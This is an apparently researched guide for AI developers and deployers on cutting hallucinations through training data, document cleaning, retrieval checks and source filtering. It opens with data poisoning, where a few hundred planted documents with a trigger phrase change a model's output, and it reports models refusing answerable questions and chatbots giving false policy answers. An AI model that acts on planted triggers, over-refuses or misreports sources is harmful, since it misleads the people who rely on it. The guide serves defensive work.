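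A developer therefore cannot assume that planted text is harmless because it is a tiny share of the collection. But making a model produce gibberish after a rare phrase may not be comparable to making it repeat a false claim about vaccines. The collection contains many true statements about vaccines that counteract the false claim, while no ordinary text counteracts the trigger phrase. The number of planted documents needed to change a factual answer may well depend on how much accurate text there is on the subject. Alber and colleagues did test false facts, but neither experiment used a model as large as today's leading products.

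Reading documents at random is unlikely to find any of the 250 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If each document had 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million documents, and a random sample of 100,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one of the 250.

The developer has to search for patterns instead. Signs include an unusual phrase that recurs across unrelated sites, a burst of new pages on an obscure subject, and many pages that trace back to one publisher. The source records from the first step make this search possible. Honest material can look the same, since hundreds of sites may carry one news agency's story, and the first reports of a new disease also come in a burst. A person should therefore review each suspicious cluster before the developer deletes it.

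### Checking fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for people to read. Reviewers can check whether each answer is true, and also whether the model already knows it, which is easier to overlook.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model now long out of date. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classified a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions in their dataset.

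The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at peak accuracy on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all but had become worse at questions it could previously answer. When the set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

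The damage spread to unrelated subjects. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model more likely to name the wrong founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to give answers that its own knowledge does not support.

Stopping training early and removing the unknown facts both worked in this experiment. A developer should not also remove the facts that the model got right only some of the time, because training on those gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right.

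Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". The table shows the results for a set in which half the facts were unknown, converted into shares of all test questions.

| Answers to unknown questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
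| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels reduced right answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points. That is a net gain if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

The experiment used a single model and short questions, but later studies are consistent with its findings. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites another in which models fine-tuned on widely known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. A bank that wants its assistant to answer questions about a new mortgage should therefore usually give the assistant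 a document containing the terms, rather than fine-tune the model on them.

Reasoning models create some false training material themselves. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the training procedure rewards the whole text if the answer is right. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) suspected in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that this also rewards false statements in the reasoning. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct the error, and still receive the full reward if its final answer is right.

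Researchers trained six small open models on factual questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and counted how often the model picked the falsehood. After training, the models picked it 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. The models learned statements they had taken back as strongly as the others. They also became less likely to decline to answer when asked about falsehoods from rewarded reasoning.

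Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a falsehood from a list would not necessarily state it unprompted. The average effect is also small. But between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, so there were many falsehoods to learn from. A developer who checks only the final answers will miss them. Discarding every example with a false sentence would probably leave very few, so it may be more practical to use shorter reasoning for questions that need only recall, though developers would need to test whether this works.

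### Why perfect data would not be enough

Suppose the developer removed every false statement. *PretrainRL* (2026) argues that the model would still hallucinate, because the main cause is the uneven frequency of facts and not dirty data. Kalai and colleagues proved a precise version of this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their simplified setting, each question has one right answer, which nothing else in the data helps to predict. All *N* training examples are valid, and some of them may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training then produces a model for which

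error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's responses that are false when questions arrive as often as they do in the training data. Declining to answer counts as valid. The singleton rate, *s*, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. *W* is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The third term allows for chance variation in which examples end up in the training data. The last term, *δ*, is the model's miscalibration.

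If 20% of 100 million birthday statements concern a person whose birthday appears only once, then *s* is 0.20 and 2/*W* is 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. Before subtracting the miscalibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least about 18% of these birthdays wrong, even if its training data contained no false ones.

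Singletons help estimate how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised the underlying method, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

The proof relates a model's errors in writing answers to its errors in judging them. It uses the model as a judge that calls an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*W*. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate is at least about twice this judge's error rate on an even mixture of valid answers and random wrong ones. They point out that if a person's birthday is missing from the data, the right date can be treated as if it were drawn after training, so the judge can do no better than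 a coin toss. If such people make up 20% of the cases, the judge is wrong about 10% of the time, and the model's error rate is at least about 20%.

The floor is close to the best possible result for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple method that memorises every date it has seen and otherwise guesses at random, declining to answer at the same rate as in the training data. Its error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%. But the formula is of little use for small collections. The floor drops to about 8% with 1 million statements and below zero with 10,000, so the formula cannot predict the errors of a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

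The theorem depends on *δ*, the difference between how often the model produces answers it considers more probable than 1/*W* and how often those answers occur in the training data. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero, since otherwise the model could improve its predictions by raising or lowering the probabilities of those answers together. The theorem therefore applies to a model that has just been pretrained. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the data does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model learns how often to decline but not whose birthdays it doesn't know.

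A post-trained model can avoid the theorem's lower bound on hallucination by declining to give any date it has not seen, like the fixed-list system described earlier. Its *δ* is then about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate. Suppliers misread the theorem if they cite it as proof that a finished product must hallucinate.

### Repeating facts on purpose

If facts seen once cause errors, repeating some of them might reduce those errors, although developers work hard to remove repetition. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which *PNAS* published in February 2026 with two of the theorem's authors as reviewers.

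They first trained a very simple model on 10,000 statements about films to learn which item tends to follow which. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of its generated statements that were false rose from about zero to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples extra times.

The best-known result comes from T5-Small, trained on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. They suggest that the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so generated them more often, in place of doubtful ones. The repetition deliberately increases miscalibration, the quantity that the theorem subtracts.

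The 40% figure may not apply to most current chatbots, because T5 models have a different design from them and from GPT-2. Timing had the opposite effect on the two GPT-2 models in the study. Late repetition increased their hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had no benefit in any model. The paper's conclusion still recommends repetition in the final stage, which would be the wrong choice for a GPT-style model if these results carry over.

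The method left T5-Small less accurate than it would have been without repetition, although the paper says that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. Once repetition began, the model's accuracy when prompted for a fact stayed roughly level, while without repetition it kept improving slowly.

Repeating documents lowers the measured singleton rate without adding any facts. Printing every obituary twice would bring the rate to zero, but the model would still be missing the same birthdays. The theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes independent examples. Miao and Kearns saw something similar in their simple model, where repeating a few examples reduced hallucination and repeating all of them had no effect.

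This suggests that a developer can use both deduplication and deliberate repetition. Copies of a document repeat its errors along with its facts, and they occur wherever somebody happened to copy, so the developer should still remove them. Two independent articles that give the same date are more valuable because they confirm each other, and a developer who also removes texts with the same meaning should be careful to keep both. After deduplication, the developer can repeat a small set of checked facts.

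Miao and Kearns repeated randomly chosen examples. They expect that repeating singletons would work better but have not tested this. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. A developer who tries the method should therefore train a second version without the repetition and compare the two on questions about other facts.

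## Cleaning a firm's own documents and limiting answers to them

A deployer that cannot change the training data can still clean its own documents and have the model answer only from them. This works best for questions about the firm's own prices, products and terms, where what the model learned in training is of little use.

A retailer might have two versions of its refund policy among its documents. The 2024 version lets customers return any item within 60 days of delivery. The current version, which applies to orders placed since 1 March 2026, allows 30 days and excludes sale items unless they are faulty. A customer who ordered a lamp in a sale in June 2026 asks how long she has to return it. She can't return it unless it is faulty, but an assistant that reads the old version will tell her that she has 60 days, which is wrong even though the answer is grounded (supported by a document).

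Air Canada had to pay for a contradiction of this kind. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

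Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the error may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model. Either way, the link to the correct page did not protect the airline. Comparing the chatbot's replies with the pages they linked to would have exposed the contradiction.

### Owners, dates and old versions

The firm should first list everything the search can reach, including attachments, help pages, email templates and old slides. Each document needs a named owner who vouches for it, an effective date, a next review date, and a list of the countries, products and customers it covers. A file's "last modified" date is a poor substitute for the effective date because it changes when someone corrects a typo. If nobody will own a document, the firm should remove it from the search.

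The firm should remove superseded versions from the search index, though it may need to keep them in its archive for disputes. Deleting the original file may not be enough, because the index holds its own copy of the text. After updating the index, the retailer can check that the 2024 policy is gone by searching for a phrase that appears only in that version.

But the retailer has a good reason to wait, because customers who ordered before March 2026 keep the 60-day period. Until the last of those periods ends, the retailer can label each version with the order dates it covers and have software select the right one before the model receives any text. If the order date is missing, the assistant should ask the customer for it.

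Hiding an old version from the customer's list of sources is not enough. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools that answer from databases of legal material. An overruled case is the legal equivalent of a superseded policy. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, so a lawyer would have had no link to show that the rule was outdated. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case flagged as overruled.

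### Resolving contradictions

Removing the 2024 policy does not remove every copy of its contents. The retailer's help page may still list 60 days, and so may a delivery leaflet that is otherwise up to date. Magesh and colleagues found a similar problem in Lexis+ AI, a legal tool from LexisNexis. It cited a case that was still valid, but relied on that case's description of an older ruling that the US Supreme Court had since overturned.

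To find such conflicts, the retailer can have a language model list every statement on one topic at a time, such as the return period, with its source. A person then compares the statements. The policy's owner should decide which statement is right and correct the others. Leaving the choice to the assistant is risky because it may follow three old leaflets instead of the one current policy.

Some apparent contradictions are differences in scope. If the retailer allows 60 days in Germany and 30 in Britain, both pages are correct, but each must name its country. Stating a rule in full in only one document and linking to it from the others also helps, because a change then requires a single edit.

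### Splitting text without losing its conditions

Search software usually splits long documents into passages. Suppose the current refund policy gives the 30-day return period in its first paragraph and excludes sale items in its fourth. If the software splits the policy between these paragraphs, a question about the return period may retrieve only the first, and the assistant will promise the customer a refund on a lamp she bought on sale.

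The firm should therefore split its documents at headings, keep each rule with its exceptions, and repeat the document's title, effective date and scope at the top of every passage. A one-page policy needs no splitting. In *Sufficient Context*, a study led from Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept sentences and tables whole where possible and placed each table's title directly before it. When they had to split a large table, they repeated the column headings in each part. They did not test these choices separately, but a row that reads "Sale items, 0, No" means nothing without its headings.

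Supplying much more text is a poor substitute for splitting documents carefully. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that longer contexts bring in irrelevant material that makes answers worse. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased how often the supplied text contained enough information to answer, and that raising it to 10,000 made practically no further difference.

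### Testing whether the search finds the right passage

The firm should test the search separately from the answers. Its test set already records the source document for each answer, so the firm can mark the passages each question needs, run the search alone and count the questions for which it retrieves all of them. If the system gives the model five passages and the one on sale items ranks sixth, no instruction to the model will help. The retailer should also count how often the search retrieves the 2024 policy for orders the policy does not cover.

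A search that depends on matching words may miss the refund policy page when a customer asks "Can I send the lamp back?", because the question contains neither "refund" nor "policy". A system can also use an irrelevant source whose wording resembles the question. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

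They also traced the likely causes of each tool's hallucinations. An answer could have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply or had been overruled | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |

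Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant material but misread it, so checking its answers against the retrieved passages would have helped more than better search.

### Asking for quotations first

Once the model has the right passages, its instructions must limit the answer to them. For long documents, Anthropic, which develops Claude, recommends that the model first copy out the relevant sentences word for word, or state that it found none, and then answer only from those quotations. After drafting, the model should look for a quotation that supports each claim and remove any claim without one. Anthropic also suggests telling the model not to use its general knowledge. It warns that these techniques do not eliminate hallucinations, and it gives no figures for how much they help.

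The retailer's instruction might read: "Copy the sentences that answer the question, including any exceptions. Answer only from those sentences and cite the passage after each claim. If no sentence answers the question, tell the customer that the policy does not cover it and offer to pass the question to a colleague." The instruction asks for exceptions because quoting only "within 30 days" would mislead a customer who bought a lamp on sale, even though the quotation is accurate.

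An ordinary program can check that each quotation appears in the document, ignoring differences in spacing. This takes very little computation and catches invented quotations, which even specialised products still produce. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw assistant. In April 2026 a US federal appeals court found that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations.

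### Checking that the passage supports the claim

A quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim it is cited for. The next check therefore compares each claim, including any conditions, with the cited passage. For example, "You have 30 days from the date of purchase" fails if the period in the policy starts at delivery. A second language model or a smaller model trained for the task can make this comparison.

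Checking only for names, dates and similar items that are missing from the source would catch few errors. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced only 5% of the contradictions with the source to such items in a small sample of faulty outputs. Their system, built at Microsoft, combines three small detection models and uses GPT-4 to rewrite the sentences they flag.

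In a test on 630 points from summaries, the system flagged 25. A human reviewer agreed with 15 of the flags and found that rewriting had fixed 10 of those 15. The test does not show how many errors the system missed. In a month of live use, the system had to block 3.2% of outputs with detection alone and 0.58% when it also used rewriting. GPT-4 both rewrote the text and served as the benchmark in the live monitoring, so these figures may be too favorable. Detection typically took 1.2 seconds. With rewriting, the slowest 2% of requests took about 7 seconds or more.

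A firm that automatically deletes unsupported claims should check what remains. If the software removes a badly cited sentence about sale items but keeps "You can return your order within 30 days", the answer is worse than before because it leaves out a condition the customer needs. When a necessary condition fails the check for support, the assistant should rewrite the whole answer or decline to answer.

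### What remained in commercial legal tools

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its tool, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its key claims.

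Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 41% and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, which had no documents, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Access to documents helped, but the claims of hallucination-free citations were true only in that the links led to real documents.

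Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, drew on a much smaller collection of articles by the company's own lawyers. It hallucinated on about one question in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it answered only 19% accurately and 62% incompletely. Its collection was too narrow for many of the questions. When it and Westlaw's tool did give full answers, these were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's, so using a small, carefully written collection does not guarantee reliable answers.

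Answer length may have contributed to Westlaw's high hallucination rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer contains more claims that can be wrong. The retailer can reduce this risk by having its assistant answer only the question asked.

The researchers chose difficult questions, so the rates do not show how often lawyers encountered errors in daily work. Both vendors disputed the findings and have since released new products. The study remains useful mainly for its classification of errors and as a warning about the term "hallucination-free".

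### When the documents do not contain the answer

Joren and colleagues call the supplied text "sufficient" if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. If the retailer's assistant receives both refund policies without dates, the text is insufficient, but it becomes sufficient if the passages give their effective dates and the question gives the order date. Sufficient text can still be false. For the lamp, the 2024 policy alone would pass this test because it gives a definite answer of 60 days.

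The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and tested models from mid-2024 on them. The text was sufficient to answer about 63 of the questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient text: declined | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
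| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

With so few questions, the differences between models are uncertain. But all three made more errors when the text was insufficient, and two made far more.

Incomplete documents can be worse than none. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions for which the documents were insufficient. These may have been harder, so the documents may not explain the whole increase. The researchers suggest that any supplied text makes a model more confident. For the retailer, a refunds page that does not mention sale items may be more likely to lead to a wrong answer than an empty search result.

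One remedy is to have a model judge whether the text is sufficient before the assistant answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. Joren and colleagues advise against declining every time this check fails, because the models they tested answered 35–62% of questions correctly even with insufficient text, often from memory. That advice suits general-knowledge questions better than questions about a retailer's refund policy. If the text doesn't give the retailer's terms, the assistant should decline, because it could only guess at them.

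The system can search again before declining to answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a newer Google product in which a checking model identifies missing information and starts another search for it. If the first search found the return period but nothing on sale items, the second would look for "sale" or "discount". The system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions about 2,676 PDF files, even when it had to choose among four document collections. The announcement does not report how many of the remaining 9.9% were wrong answers and how many were refusals, so a buyer would have to measure that.

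### Recognising faulty documents

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice defects in the text they receive. It takes questions that leading models could answer and alters the question or the text in 176 ways. The changes include removing a necessary fact, making a term ambiguous and introducing a contradiction, such as two figures for the same company's revenue. The model should still answer if the change is mild, but should decline and identify the defect if it is more serious.

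The evaluation covered more than 30 models, the newest from mid-2025. With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models declined when they should have, because a model that declined but named the wrong defect counted as a failure. The reason still matters to a deployer, because the retailer can learn from "The documents disagree" that its policy pages need fixing, while "I could not find this" suggests that information is missing.

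GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

These defects were artificial, but a firm can copy the method with little effort. The retailer could take 20 questions that its assistant answers well, then delete the return period from one document, add the 2024 policy beside the current one, and ask about a "gold member refund" that does not exist. In each case the assistant should now refuse or offer a correction instead of answering. The retailer should also make some harmless changes, such as rewording a paragraph, to see whether the assistant starts to decline too often.

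### Searching too much

Many assistants decide for themselves how often to search. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, to nine models that could search Wikipedia. Search raised the average share of answerable questions that the models answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

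Most of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The drawbacks of extra searches are better established. With o4-mini, correct answers stopped increasing after about seven searches, while correct refusals kept falling and costs kept rising. A deployer can test different search limits on its own questions and keep the lowest one that does not reduce correct answers.

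The models did worst on questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. With search, they correctly declined or asked for clarification in only 22.0% of these cases. "Can I still get a refund?" similarly leaves out the order date, which searching won't reveal. The retailer should list the details its assistant must have before it searches.

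Xie and colleagues also found that models declined to answer more reliably when the search returned text stating that no answer existed. Firms often document only what they offer. Adding a sentence such as "We do not refund gift cards" gives the assistant something to quote and makes it less likely to invent an exception.

### Testing whether the answer comes from the documents

A model can read the right page and still answer from memory. If the retailer is well known, the model may have learned its 60-day policy in training and repeat it even when the documents give the 30-day policy. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a test for this. Software replaces dates and the names of people, organisations and places in both the question and the documents. The model answers the altered version, and the software restores the original names in the answer.

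The researchers make three altered copies of each question, replacing the retailer's name with an invented one. An answer drawn from the documents should stay the same, but one based on what the model remembered about the retailer may change without the real name as a cue. The system declines to answer unless at least two of the three new answers match the original.

They compared this with other methods on GPT-5.1, whose results are in the table, and on two open-weight models. HotpotQA and MIRAGE are sets of factual questions with supporting passages. In FaithEval, the passages are misleading or lack the answer, so the model should always decline.

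| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy (declined) | MIRAGE: accuracy (declined) | FaithEval: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93.2% (0.1%) | 91.3% (0.6%) | 5.1% |
| Prompt that encourages declining | 91.4% (2.0%) | 85.9% (5.8%) | 38.7% |
| Sufficiency check | 78.2% (14.3%) | 44.7% (49.6%) | 70.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 93.9% (0.3%) | 93.0% (0.5%) | 70.1% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.1 answered almost every question in FaithEval that it should have declined. The sufficiency check and Twin Worlds both prevented about 70% of those answers, but the sufficiency check also declined half of the MIRAGE questions. Twin Worlds avoided nearly all of these unnecessary refusals. On a fourth set, which tests factual claims, Twin Worlds had a smaller advantage, with 65.5% accuracy compared with 62.6% for the plain prompt.

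The method works best when the text contains recognisable names. It requires three extra answers for every question, so the retailer might reserve it for questions about money or run it on a weekly sample. It cannot detect an outdated document. If the search returns only the 2024 policy, the answer "60 days" will pass, because it follows from the page whatever the retailer is called.

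## Excluding unreliable sources by filter and by instruction

A firm can correct its own documents but not the web pages its assistant finds, some of which will contain jokes, rumours, advertising or deliberate falsehoods. To keep this material out of the assistant's answers, the firm can use a filter to remove pages before the model reads them, or let the model read them and instruct it to disregard them.

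Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant answers questions about medicines, and a forum post recommends doubling the dose of semaglutide, a diabetes drug. A filter that blocks the forum keeps the post from reaching the answer through search. If the pharmacy instead tells the model to ignore forum posts, the model still reads the post and has to keep its contents out of the answer. In experiments, models often identify such text as unreliable and use it anyway.

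### Setting up a filter

OpenAI's web search tool can limit a search to up to 100 allowed domains or exclude up to 100 blocked domains. Each entry also covers the site's subdomains, such as a newspaper's separate address for its blogs. The documentation's sample request about semaglutide allows five medical sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US drug regulator, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The blocked list should make no difference there, because the allowed list already excludes every other site. Anthropic's tool offers the same two lists, but a request can use only one, according to LangChain's *Interface WebSearch20250305Options*, the reference page of a software library that connects to the tool.

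An allowed list excludes sites that nobody has reviewed, even excellent ones, while a blocked list lets them through. The pharmacy can use an allowed list because a few dozen publishers cover most questions about medicines. A general assistant usually needs a blocked list, but 100 entries cannot cover thousands of junk sites. A firm that needs more entries can run its own search and drop unwanted pages before it calls the model.

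Ranking rules are a milder kind of filter. They move a source down the search results so that it is seldom among the few pages the model reads. This suits sources that are useful only for some questions. Forum posts, for example, may be the best source on which pill box is easiest to open but a poor one on doses.

OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface does not support domain filters for its web search. Deployers who use that search must either switch to the newer interface to filter domains or rely on an instruction. OpenAI's documentation gives an example instruction to prioritise reliable, up-to-date sources such as peer-reviewed research and health organisations. Such an instruction is quick to write, but it leaves the choice of pages to the model.

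Filters also need checking. A developer reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases* that blocked sites were among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests. The number varied from 5 to 65 between runs. Another participant could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs. Nobody in the thread established the cause, or whether the blocked pages had affected any answers. OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, usually more than it cites, so an ordinary program can compare these addresses with the blocked list before the customer sees the answer.

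### Google's changes after the rock and glue answers

In May 2024, soon after Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, the feature recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) traces both answers to facetious Reddit posts and articles from the satirical site *The Onion*. Google acknowledged odd and erroneous answers in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, but said that a very large number of the circulating screenshots were fake.

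Google's explanation of the rock answer, quoted by Search Engine Land, shows why it would have been hard to prevent with a list of blocked or allowed sites. Nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and there was hardly any serious material on the question. The AI Overview linked to a copy of a satirical article on the website of a geological software company. Blocking *The Onion* would not have excluded that copy, and an allowlist might have included the company's site because a geology company seems like a sensible source on rocks.

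Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries, for which no AI Overview should appear, and limited the use of satire and humour. It also limited the use of posts by ordinary users in answers that could give misleading advice, according to 9to5Google. The first change makes the system decline to answer, while the limits on satire and user posts work like filters.

It is hard to tell how well the changes worked. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that the company found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with AI Overviews, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. That figure leaves out false answers that don't violate a content policy. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that in July 2025 Google still showed no AI Overviews for the offending queries. The April Fool's story about bees powering computers, described in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, got through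 about nine months after Google announced its limits on satire.

### Testing whether a model can ignore a page

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested the instruction directly. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and rambling texts of unknown origin. Each document carried a source label. Because the subjects did not exist, a model could not have learned the answers in training.

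In one test, the model received a single unreliable document containing the answer, along with 15 irrelevant ones. The prompt told it to ignore any source that was not unambiguously trustworthy, and to say "I don't know" if it lacked reliable information. Another test added a reliable document that gave a slightly different figure. In the last test, the model summarized a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a fact that the other lacked. The table gives the failure rates when the unreliable document was of unknown origin and the reliable one, if included, imitated the *New York Times*.

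| Model | Only the bad document: answered anyway | Documents conflict: wrong or no answer | Summary: bad document had an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 43.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 4.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 relied on the bad document every time it had no other document, but less than 5% of the time when a better document contradicted the bad one, so it could tell the two apart. The instruction to ignore the bad document had almost no effect unless another document supplied an answer.

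Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still failed in some cases. In one, it wrote in its reasoning that a fan-fiction story was creative writing and should be used with caution, but its summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

These models are now old, and a language model wrote the documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman also ran the conflict test on 413 pairs of real news articles, after inserting contradictory trivial facts such as the colour of someone's shirt. Failure rates were generally higher on these articles, perhaps because real articles resemble each other more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from an average of 9.3% to 24.0%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it seldom gave a wrong answer.

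*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) suggests why a model needs other information to draw on when it is told to ignore a page. Researchers showed a number to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and measured how far its answer moved towards that number. On general-knowledge questions, the typical effect was zero. On questions about invented quantities, the model more or less repeated the number, which the researchers note may be rational, since it had no other information. But this also means that an instruction to ignore a page is likely to fail on the questions the model knows least about, which are the ones a firm needs search for. The pharmacy can close this gap with a simple program that declines to answer whenever the search returns no page from a site the pharmacy has reviewed.

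Naming the unwanted material may backfire. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), models told not to mention something became more likely to mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did not consistently find this effect. The suppressed idea remained detectable inside the models, but less strongly than when the prompt simply mentioned it. The 2025 result is based on word probabilities in artificial English text, so I don't expect it to apply directly to full answers.

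### Weighing sources and following a ranking

A firm might take the weaker step of asking the model to give weak sources less weight. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how well models do this without help. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The experiment covered 13 models, 132 news sites and nearly 670,000 trials.

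A model that weighs its sources should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. When both sites made the same claim, the models tested changed their answers more for the reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at favoring reliable sites. The newest model tested was GPT-5.

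When prompted to rate a site's reliability first, the models gave ratings that correlated moderately (0.41) with a score based on several published rating systems. Even then, the correlation between that score and how much their answers changed was only 0.09. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such prompts as an easy improvement, but the improvement is small.

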